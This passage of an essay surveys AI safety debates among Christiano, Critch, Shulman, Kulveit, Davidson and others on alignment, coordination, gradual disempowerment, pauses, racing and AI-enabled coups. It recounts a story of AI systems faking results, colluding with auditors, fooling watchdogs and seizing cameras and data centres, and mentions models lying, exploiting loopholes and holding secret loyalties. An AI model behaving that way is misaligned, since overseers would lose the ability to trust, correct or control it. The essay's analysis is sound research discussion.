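Paul Christiano thinks that drift of this kind accounts for most of the danger in stories like the production web. He accepts that competition would push companies to automate, but doubts that automated companies would use up what people need to live unless their systems had stopped serving the owners. In his view, flaws in the systems would cause the harm, and competition explains why people would give flawed systems so much freedom.

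He does not think alignment would solve everything. In his 2021 interview with AXRP, he guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. If he knew alignment had failed as badly as possible, he would expect to lose close to 100% of the future's value, so his guess is roughly equivalent to a 10% to 20% chance of near-total loss. He considers misalignment one of the worst single problems humanity faces, but thinks it accounts for a minority of the ways humanity might fall short of its potential. He is more definite about the production web, which he thinks aligned systems would be enough to prevent.

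### Which decision goes wrong?

In the comments on Critch's 2021 post, Christiano asked him to identify the decision where an aligned automated chief executive stops serving its shareholders. The chief executive might hand over to an unaligned successor, but that would be an ordinary alignment failure. Or it might want to help its shareholders, but any spending on them would leave the company behind its rivals. Christiano asked what the company would have to give up in that case. An aligned company can automate fully, trade with other automated companies and reinvest nearly all its income, just as a ruthless one would, and still hand over its wealth when the shareholders ask for it.

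Even if competition determines how much companies produce and save, it does not determine how the proceeds are eventually spent. People already live under pressure to produce and save, and those who produce more gain influence, yet most of what they make serves somebody's wants. Christiano saw no reason for this to change once aligned machines did the work. If food or oxygen ran short, an aligned system would try as hard to secure them as other systems tried to secure electricity for their factories.

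This reply is weakest on what it means to serve shareholders. Another commenter pointed out that a company can raise the value of its shares while harming the people who hold them, for example by poisoning the town where they live. Suppose a thousand companies each use up a thousandth of the oxygen people can spare. An aligned chief executive could tell its shareholders what was happening and add, correctly, that restraint by their company alone would make almost no difference. This is the two-firm game with more players, and Christiano's question does not solve it. But whereas people in Critch's version find out too late, the owners of aligned companies get an honest warning while they can still press for a law.

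Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on advanced AI, argued in the exchange that such warnings would usually be enough. Only a few governments would have to act on them, and those governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than their own imminent deaths. They have also so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Shulman granted that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably would not. He also granted that the outcome could be different if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them. Still, he expected reasonably effective alignment of single systems to remove most of the risk.

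A commenter then gave Shulman a revised version of the flash war scenario. The leaders of two countries mistakenly believe that their AI systems are good at military bargaining. The systems are loyal but incompetent, and they sincerely recommend threats that lead to a catastrophic war. Shulman replied that a system powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction ought to be able to forecast that risk and report it. The commenter was less sure, because leaders who have seen a system succeed in many fields may trust it in one where it is weak.

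### What it costs to keep human values

Even if aligned companies serve their owners faithfully, they might lose ground to companies that spend nothing on people. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. In his example, most of the economy reinvests 99% of its income, while one group reinvests 95% and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that the group's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

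A simple model gives an even smaller loss. If everyone earns the same return, and wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the group's wealth multiplies by 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, and its share falls by roughly 31%. But the result depends heavily on how much the group spends. If it reinvested only 50%, its wealth would grow about 105-fold and it would lose about 99% of its share. Christiano's argument therefore holds only if people live on a small part of their income, which gets easier as income grows. People now consume about three-quarters of world output. In an economy a hundred times larger, the same consumption would be less than 1% of output.

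Christiano thought competition was more likely to do harm through war or a race to claim resources in space. That would be a reason to study treaties that people, or aligned machines acting for them, might make.

He relied partly on an older argument of Shulman's about competition between two civilisations that begin to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. One wants to fill it with people leading good lives, and the other wants only to spread as fast as it can. Shulman argued that the first can spread almost as fast as the second by putting off the good lives until it has nowhere left to go. Its probes would only have to carry an extra instruction to start creating those lives later. A probe needs vast amounts of technical data anyway, so the instruction might add a billionth to what it stores. Most of a probe's mass is fuel, engines and machinery, so the addition might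 slow it by a trillionth. After ten billion light years, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

Even a handicap that small would decide the race if it never ended. But the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies permanently out of reach, so the slower civilisation can fall behind only over a limited distance. Shulman adds that computers can compare copies of an instruction and correct errors, so the civilisation's purpose need not be lost to mutation over many generations, as it might be in living things.

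The economist Robin Hanson commented that the plan requires a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. He was assuming that somebody can solve a demanding alignment problem, which is to build a machine that will faithfully change its behaviour billions of years later. A civilisation that had solved alignment would sacrifice little to keep human values, while one that had not might sacrifice a great deal. This fits Christiano's view that most of the sacrifice comes from alignment.

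### Speed, degrees and an early lead

Critch answered the question about the chief executive by saying that alignment slips gradually, with the board's consent, as the board gives up its regular meetings with the system. In his account, no single decision goes wrong.

Christiano called such a system plainly misaligned because it keeps its owners happy from day to day while moving further from what they really want. An aligned chief executive would remain loyal without frequent meetings. Christiano considers this kind of misalignment a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent, and he thought people would get systems like this if the field made no progress.

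A third commenter suggested that Christiano and Critch were imagining different meetings. If a small team could correct the system in a couple of days, it is only slightly misaligned, but competition makes even those days too expensive. If correcting it takes a large part of the effort that went into training it, it was badly misaligned. The commenter guessed that Christiano expects the meetings to become much harder as systems become more capable, while Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but become uneconomic. If Christiano is right, researchers should fix the system, but if Critch is right, it may be more realistic to relieve the pressure on the board.

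Critch agreed that supporting people costs almost nothing in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when a small advantage might decide who ends up in control. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A faction in one of them comes to care more about efficient business than about people, too gradually to alarm the leaders of either culture. The faction's automated companies make its culture more productive, so the other culture feels threatened and lets a similar faction grow. The machines stay aligned with the factions throughout, but by the time the leaders notice what has happened, they can no longer control the factions.

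Christiano asked why the faction would win, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest in future influence. Critch answered that their easiest way to do so would often be to copy the faction's companies or buy into them. He added that groups with simple, shared aims may find it easier to cooperate than groups with varied ones. Christiano tested this on an imaginary widget industry in the United States and China. An American firm that gave its methods away to Chinese rivals would lose to one that sold them, and selling them would also benefit the United States. He could not see why the two industries would cooperate better than the two countries did. Critch replied that companies with very good negotiating skills might, for instance, agree to charge each other less. The exchange ended without the detailed example Christiano had asked for, so the early advantage Critch described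 remains possible but unproven.

A faction would have a clear early advantage if it used misaligned systems while everyone else waited for aligned ones. This doesn't happen in Critch's story, where the faction's machines are loyal. A version with misaligned machines may still be the most realistic, but it supports Christiano's case, because the advantage would shrink if alignment were easier.

### What the two men agreed on

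Christiano had suspected Critch of treating cooperation itself as the problem. Critch denied this and said his closest view was "Failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem", which people can solve only by being good at both cooperation and alignment. He also agreed that, for any given release date, better alignment is worth having and complements better tools for cooperation. Both men thought that better cooperation helps people deal with all kinds of problems but also brings many future problems closer. They rated improving cooperation above giving people bigger brains and below making the beliefs of people and institutions more accurate. Critch added the caveat that some beliefs are partly self-fulfilling, including the belief that others will not cooperate.

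Christiano and Critch still disagreed about whether better alignment mainly brings release dates forward and whether coordination among AI systems is a new kind of problem. Christiano expects reasonably well aligned systems to face much the same bargaining problems as people, so he would generally rather see work on today's institutions than on multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice. Critch thinks coordination is a different kind of problem for AI, or at least tied to extinction risk in a distinctive way, and that technical ideas can improve cooperation among people too. He gave the modest example of the blockchain, which lets parties commit to an arrangement in ways that everyone involved can inspect.

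### The same future as an alignment failure

Soon after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which describes a similar future but attributes it to a different cause. An "outer" failure comes from a fault in the goal that developers train a system towards, rather than from the system picking up a different goal during training.

In Christiano's story, AI systems run factories, design weapons and manage investments. People soon can no longer judge the systems' decisions directly, so they judge by results. Some early results turn out to be fake. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages from it are reassuring.

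People fix each problem as they find it. They penalise systems for frauds discovered later, install more cameras and audit the auditors. These measures work for a long time, and people grow richer and healthier. But the systems learn to make sure nothing looks wrong, as do the machines that build and maintain the sensors. People train watchdog systems to warn them, but eventually cannot tell real warnings from false ones. In the end, machines seize the cameras and data centres and feed themselves images that show only good news, while the people who might have intervened are dead or powerless.

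Competition also matters in this story. For a long time people can still shut everything down, but neither the United States nor China can do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. Even so, Christiano regards every machine in the story as misaligned, because each one looks for plans that people will approve of afterwards, whether or not people get what they want. A single aligned watchdog would have explained to people how the sensors might fail and advised them on how to prevent it. Christiano also accepts that a timely agreement, wiser institutions or a strong and competent world government could have prevented the disaster.

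Christiano's story assumes that alignment is harder and society more competent than he expects, and he did not offer it as a forecast. The outcome is also worse than he expects, mainly because he thinks people would in reality have more time and make more progress. The story is most useful as a reply to the hope that people could manage slightly misaligned systems through constant vigilance. The society in it is very vigilant, but this fails once nobody can understand what they are monitoring.

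Rohin Shah, later first author of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, reviewed the two stories together and found them quite similar. Each depends on failures of both alignment and coordination, and he thought that removing either failure, or making it much less severe, would make both stories implausible.

If Shah is right, it is more useful to ask which failure is easier to make less likely than which is the real cause. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment falls short with probability 0.4, that coordination fails with probability 0.5, and that the two are independent. If a catastrophe requires both failures, its probability is 0.2, and halving either figure lowers it to 0.1. The two are unlikely to be fully independent, since companies in a hurry have less time for alignment, so better coordination might make both failures less likely.

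### Does the objection reach gradual disempowerment?

Kulveit and colleagues pose a harder problem for this view, because they describe people losing influence over whole institutions without any AI system obviously acting against its owner. Tom Davidson, who also studies AI-enabled coups, argued in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the most convincing versions of this scenario either depend on misalignment or end with a few people holding most of the power.

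Davidson accepts that wages may disappear, but people own the capital, and very capable AI systems could invest it for them. If the systems earned wages of their own, people could tax them, or competition among cheap copies might drive those wages down to the cost of running the machines. Most people could still become powerless, since only a minority own much capital. But Davidson doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would also lose control. If alignment were solved, they would have truthful advisers, strong selfish reasons to listen and few others to bargain with. He guessed that everyone losing power despite solved alignment was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

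Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument about organisations. Shareholders, directors and ministers want to keep their power, so they will not knowingly give an AI system control of their organisation and tell it to serve an abstract mission. They will ask their advisers what a proposed change would lead to, and vote against it if it would make them irrelevant. They don't need to cooperate to do this, since each only has to protect their own position.

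Kulveit replied that even powerful people have less control than this suggests. Chief executives and prime ministers often serve the institutions they nominally lead, and he expects an institution's AI systems to serve it too. His example was the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the monarch's name although the monarch no longer has any real say in how the government spends it. A critic answered that British kings lost their powers through rebellion and the threat of it, which makes the example look more like a violent takeover than a quiet loss of influence.

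Kulveit and Greenblatt disagree about whom the systems will be aligned with. The definition of an operator includes organisations, so a system could be perfectly aligned with a tax authority while every official in it lost influence. Better alignment techniques would let people choose whether a system serves the institution or the people in charge of it, but people would still have to make that choice.

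The two sides also disagree about how much a group hurts its competitive position by keeping humans in control. One of Greenblatt's opponents imagined a competition in which Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, while Group B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. The opponent argued that B would therefore lose. Greenblatt replied that if alignment is solved, B's AI can pursue power exactly as A's does and still let people decide how to use the results. B's AI would also have to keep people alive, but he noted that feeding everyone costs only about 1% of world output.

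He then considered the case where alignment is not yet solved. Suppose B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead, and the leader takes everything. If B never pauses, it wins half the time. If it spends one month on alignment, it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, a probability of 2/6. If the month's work succeeds half the time, B both wins and is in control in one case out of six, a third of its original chance of winning. The loss is severe, but it happens only once, and it comes from the difficulty of alignment, not from gradual disempowerment. His opponent expected the losses to continue, because checking that a system is aligned would still take substantial resources, and groups that skipped the checks would keep gaining.

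Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, raised an objection that also applies to Christiano. A person may want to avoid trouble now, keep a comforting belief and be safe in twenty years. An AI system that satisfies the first two wishes is following that person's preferences even if the third goes unmet. A bad outcome therefore does not prove that the system was misaligned, and a system that only gives people what they want will not give them wisdom they lack.

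Davidson made the best case he could that people could be disempowered even if alignment were solved, but it has a similar central weakness. In his scenario, companies are able to make truthful AI but sell flattering AI because customers prefer it, and then come to believe their own marketing. The few people who still use truthful systems are always outvoted. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought the risk was fairly small, since companies would have strong reasons to keep truthful systems for their own use.

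One of the paper's authors offered an analogy for a world where everyone has a loyal representative. Monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city, and some have human advocates who sincerely represent them. The advocates can't earn as much as people who work only for themselves, and the city keeps bidding for the land. Eventually even the monkeys with investments sell their land and go broke paying rent. This answers Greenblatt's point about cheap food, because growth that makes food cheaper can make land more expensive. The author was not certain of the conclusion, and thought it depended on whether collective action problems get easier or harder when everyone gets smarter at once.

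The objection therefore counts against the claim that all of humanity would lose control to well-aligned machines, but it gives much less reassurance to the majority who own little and hold no office. Davidson suggests leaving much of the problem until later, since a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond with the help of powerful AI. But the loss of influence may be gradual even if progress in AI is not. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that these accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If the technology keeps improving while people wait, they may have less power to respond by the time the problem is clear.

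### What one more researcher adds

Much of the exchange between Christiano and Critch was about what a technically able newcomer should work on. Critch thought a newcomer would do more good on problems with many operators and many systems, because large companies would pay for alignment anyway. He did not want existing alignment researchers to change fields. He said he would reconsider if trillion-dollar companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want.

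Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment in 2021, so a few more made a large proportional difference. He expected much larger investment later, and thought early work would make that investment more productive, since fields are hard to expand quickly. AI might also advance too fast for people to start from nothing when the problem became urgent. He doubted that commercial incentives would be enough, because customers may be happy with a system that only appears to do a good job.

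In 2021, Shah guessed that technical researchers could do slightly more good in alignment, other things being equal. He thought it mattered more which subject a person found more interesting.

The argument from small numbers is much weaker in 2026. The leading AI companies have alignment teams, and many more people train commercial models to follow instructions. If a field's progress grows with the logarithm of its size, one more person adds ten times as much to a field of 50 as to a field of 500. Critch predicted that researchers worried about extinction would keep neglecting problems with many operators and many systems for another three to five years, or until between 2024 and 2026. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues were still calling for work as basic as estimating how much influence people have lost, which suggests he was about right.

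But a field can also be small because it is hard to do anything useful in it. Christiano was sceptical of most of the technical coordination research that Critch recommended, and the fact that few people work on it does not show that he was wrong. Shulman was sceptical of multi-agent reinforcement learning for the further reason that aligned systems could do the research themselves once they were smart enough. He thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the people developing AI. That is a reason to work on agreements and regulation now, but not necessarily on algorithms that help machines bargain.

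AI labour may change the comparison again. Davidson expects people to assign millions of AI systems to alignment research, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person. If those systems are aligned well enough to do honest work, they could make their successors better aligned, and one more human researcher would then add little. Otherwise, their research may be useless or mislead the people who rely on it. The case for adding a human researcher is therefore strongest for work on whether people can trust AI research they cannot check themselves, and much weaker for work on making products more obedient, which companies have strong reasons to pay for.

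## The case for buying time, by agreement or by a lead

If alignment is the problem to solve first, researchers need to solve it before anyone builds a system that would cause a catastrophe if misaligned. Some people think the industry is moving too fast for that, and that more time would help more than any particular line of research. Some of them want developers and governments to agree to slow down or stop, while others want one country or company to get far enough ahead that it can be careful even if its rivals don't agree to slow down.

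### Halting until alignment is solved

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied alignment since the 2000s, asks for the longest delay. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think the halt might have to last for decades.

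Their case rests on four premises. The first is that today's methods do not reliably produce aligned systems. Training sets billions of numerical weights automatically, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give a system a particular goal. Models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, although developers have tried hard to stop them. The second premise is that ASI could arrive soon, especially if AI systems take over AI research. The third is that a misaligned ASI could permanently disempower people, leaving no chance to learn from the mistake. The fourth is that even a 10% chance of extinction, roughly what many experts estimate, is far more than governments tolerate from the nuclear industry.

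Because of the last premise, people who expect alignment to succeed can still support a halt. But a halt would also delay advanced AI, which might save many lives. About 60 million people die each year, and a 10% chance of extinction amounts to about 800 million expected deaths among people now alive. Even if AI would have prevented every death from the day it arrived, removing the whole risk would justify a halt of about 13 years. The justified halt would be much longer if we counted future generations, and shorter if it removed only part of the risk.

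Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems, agreement among experts that its methods work on ASI, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring.

The draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, is thought to have used. Runs of more than 10^22 would need approval. But the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could use a run too small to need approval to match the capability of a banned run in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient, though they dislike restricting research.

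A much shorter pause might be enough if AI systems could do most of the alignment research, as Davidson expects. Scher and colleagues doubt this because early systems may not be able to solve the hard problems, more capable ones would be more dangerous to build, and both may be untrustworthy.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* provides some evidence on the first of these doubts. The company, which makes the Claude models, gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over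 cleanly to full-scale commercial models. AI systems can evidently do useful alignment work when people know how to score the answer. The experiment provides little evidence about problems that people don't know how to score, where an untrustworthy researcher could do the most harm.

### Pausing alone and pausing together

A halt that binds only cautious developers may let the least cautious catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the two countries agreed to pause without global enforcement, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up.

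Whether a pause by one developer reduces risk depends on who might overtake it and how likely that is. Suppose the first ASI decides the outcome, the leading developer's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which a pause would cut to 5%, and a careless rival's system has a 20% chance. If the rival overtakes during the pause with probability *q*, the total risk is 0.05(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q*, or 0.05 + 0.15*q*. The pause reduces the risk only if *q* is below one-third.

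In *When AI builds itself*, written in June 2026 for Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark apply similar reasoning to companies. Their main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, though people still chose what to work on. If AI systems start making those choices too, small faults in alignment might grow from one generation to the next. Favaro and Clark want the world to be able to pause so that alignment research and public institutions can keep up. One company could pause immediately, but they think this would mostly change which company was in the lead.

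A shared pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it, and who judges whether either condition has been met. Otherwise a company could always claim that the dangerous moment hadn't arrived, or had already passed. Each developer would also need to verify that the others had stopped, because a company that continued in secret could end up with the lead. Verifying this would be harder than verifying a missile treaty, because a training run is easier to hide than a silo and the inputs to training have many ordinary uses.

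Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a sensible policy for a firm in a stag hunt, which needs to be confident that its rivals will act carefully before it does so itself. Verification can provide that confidence.

Critics doubt both the plan and the motive. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called a slowdown "literally impossible" and said he did not think Anthropic really wanted one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The suspicion is reasonable, since a promise to pause requires nothing of a company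 while its condition looks unlikely to be met. But MIRI, which has no AI products to sell, reaches the same conclusion about pausing alone.

### When extra time is worth most

MIRI wants to stop early because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. Training is also easier to control than use, because once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control everyone who can run it as well as everyone who might train another.

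In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models far more informative, and believes that one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. He supports pacing, or limiting how fast capability grows, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

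Both arguments have some merit, because researchers learn more from models that resemble the dangerous ones but have less room for error when working with them. Amodei himself estimated in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, misaligned agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, a slowdown has to begin very soon to help much.

The larger disagreement is over how much time alignment needs. A developer with a big enough lead might have a year or two to work on it without any agreement, but no plausible lead would be enough if alignment needs decades.

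### One decision-maker at the top

A large enough lead would remove the rivals altogether. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a dominant AI system, a world democracy, or a set of global norms with effective enforcement. Bostrom thinks that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. One reason to want a good one is that it would solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable when many independent powers share the top level.

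Suppose one owner buys both firms in the two-firm game. The owner now collects the combined payoff, which is highest when both firms are careful, so it makes both careful without needing promises or trust. This removes the collective action problem between the firms, but everyone else now depends on what the owner wants and whether anyone can restrain it. If the product harms people whose losses don't reduce the owner's payoff, the merger gives the owner no reason to care about them.

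In a unipolar world, a struggle over who controls the leader would replace coordination among developers. Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis suggests that this struggle would start early, since outsiders will want a share in controlling any powerful system. An agreement can also raise the question of control, because a coalition strong enough to stop every country from building ASI would have some of a singleton's powers, and people would have to decide who ran it.

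### A lead that pays for caution

Amodei and his company propose an American lead over China that is well short of a singleton. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly, and would make governments afraid to regulate. American models were several months ahead when the paper appeared in May 2026. Anthropic thought that tighter controls on chips, and on Chinese companies' copying of American models, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also expected safety talks with China to go best with that lead.

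In Greenblatt's earlier example, Group B was roughly level with its rival, so even a month's pause carried a serious risk of falling behind. If it had a longer lead, equally likely to be anything from 12 to 24 months, it could pause for a year without that risk. After an 18-month pause, it would still have a 50% chance of being ahead.

The chip controls are the most solid part of the plan. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, would produce 4% as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

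The argument also depends on the leader being more careful than the country behind it. As evidence, Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In a US government test, a version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are evidence of weaker protection against misuse, but they provide little evidence on whether Chinese systems are worse aligned with their operators.

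A bigger difficulty is that a national lead doesn't belong to any one company. An American developer whose closest rival is also American gains little time from China being 18 months behind. The American companies would still have to hold back together, although this is easier than coordinating internationally because there are fewer of them and one government can regulate them all. Amodei accepts this, and wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits with government help. His plan therefore still depends on agreement, but among fewer parties at first.

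He also admits a tension in his strategy. He believes the leading company can do the most to pull others towards safer practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If rivals respond to a lead by moving faster, it provides less time than intended.

### How a rival would respond

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) develop this objection for a race between states to build ASI. Supporters of such a race usually assume that the first state to succeed will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

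If an American ASI could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. It might choose a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike on data centres, hoping to avoid all-out war. If Chinese spies could steal the model instead, China would have less need to attack, but the United States would lose its lead.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not understand what ASI could do, but then there would be no race. The United States might hide its progress, which is unlikely given the size of the data centres. Or China might hold off from war because it thought it could win the race, but this requires a race so close that neither side has time for safety. A rival therefore has most reason to prevent the kind of lead that would leave time for caution.

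They add that a military advantage would be decisive only if capabilities improved too quickly for other states to respond. Improvement that fast would also leave little time to work out how to control the system.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, and illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US gets 10, China gets 10 | US gets 0, China gets 2 |
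| **US races** | US gets 2, China gets 0 | US gets 1, China gets 1 |

(Read in the usual order, their own table gives the 2 to the state that holds back alone, but their explanation requires the order shown here.)

Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. Restraint is worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, so even weak verification would be enough. But if a government thought winning alone was worth 12 instead of 2, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and racing would be better at every value of *p*. The conclusion that weak verification is enough therefore depends on leaders believing that even the winner of a race would probably suffer war, loss of control or the collapse of its own political system.

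Another of their examples shows why a government might race even if it took the danger seriously. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build ASI, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. An agreement could change their minds by lowering the chance that China builds it to below 10%. A better appreciation of the other dangers could also change their minds. If racing also carried an independent 15% chance of war, its total risk would be 23.5%, which is higher than the 20% risk of holding back.

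Anthropic could reply that it isn't seeking a decisive advantage. *2028* describes a continuing contest with no finish line, in which a lead of a year or two is useful but not final. Such a lead would frighten China less. But Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. A Chinese official who believed this would have good reason to worry about a two-year gap. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei hasn't explained how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Bauschard adds that the United States might not control AI that powerful either.

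Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect sabotage to be a central part of a rival's response. They argue that states can already threaten one another's AI projects through cyberattacks and other means, and that this may soon deter any state from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. They call this deterrent mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing it rather than urging anyone to attack, and suggest ways to keep it stable.

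Deterrence of this kind could buy time without a treaty, but each side would have to recognise a dangerous project early enough to stop it and trust the other not to treat ordinary AI development as a bid for supremacy. Verification would help with both, so deterrence works best alongside some cooperation.

Nobody has observed a race to ASI, so there is little evidence about how states would behave in one. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence because players risk nothing by escalating, but it suggests that people easily understand the motive for a pre-emptive attack.

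Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for an American lead partly to prevent lasting totalitarian rule. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) criticises him because he appeared to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable harm. Even if the United States won without a war, its monopoly could give a dictator at home the same tools of coercion.

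### When the leader's systems are loyal

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. A summary of the work, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, explains that even dictators currently rely on other people to keep them in power. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse to take part in a coup, but if AI systems could do their jobs, a small group might no longer need their help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the most likely plotters are heads of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

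They identify three risk factors. An AI workforce might be loyal only to the leaders of an institution. AI systems might have secret loyalties that their users can't easily detect. And a few people might have exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill at strategy, weapons development or cyberattack.

Better alignment affects these risks differently. It makes an AI workforce loyal to one leader more useful for a coup, because the leader can count on every system to obey. It can help against secret loyalties, since a system that secretly works for someone else isn't aligned with the operator who thinks they control it, and researchers can develop ways to detect this. It doesn't reduce the danger of exclusive access, which grows as the leading project pulls further ahead.

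Davidson and colleagues recommend that projects share their most capable systems with several stakeholders and that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one independent supplier. A country could follow this advice and keep its lead over foreign rivals. A single company or ministry far ahead of all others in the country would be harder to restrain. But each additional group with access is another possible target for spies.

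Katzke and Futerman want superintelligent systems to follow moral or constitutional principles that override their operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons answer to courts and legislatures, and worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. These proposals go beyond intent alignment, because they would sometimes require a system to disobey its operator. Engineers might be able to build such a system, but somebody would have to write the rules and make the leading developer adopt them before that developer became powerful enough to ignore them.

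A halt could also be abused, since it would involve tracking chips and watching researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the present course much more dangerous, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. They note that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research. No one has comparable experience of restraining a few people with sole control of a superintelligence. But the monitoring might have to continue for decades, and every participating government would have to remain trustworthy throughout.

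## Do groups of aligned systems behave well?

A pause or a lead would give researchers time to align individual systems, but companies would then deploy those systems in groups. Some already do, with a few agents writing code while others assign and check the work. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment does not compose, meaning that good behaviour by each system does not carry over to the group. He reasons that if a model's alignment is supposed to justify deploying it, the model must still behave well when it interacts with other aligned models. If people need a separate standard for the group, that justification has failed. An aligned group would also have to deal with people, institutions and other groups, so the same problem would arise again at that level.

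This claim is less surprising when the systems serve different operators, since the example of the two firms with loyal advisers already proves it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) gives a more everyday hypothetical example. Three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure restaurant tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems raise prices to match the apparent demand. Hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty, even though every system does its job.

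If all the agents serve one operator, conflicts of interest cannot explain a failure. Even so, in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn organisations in this position that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Most of the recent experiments bear on this single-operator case.

### Teams with one goal

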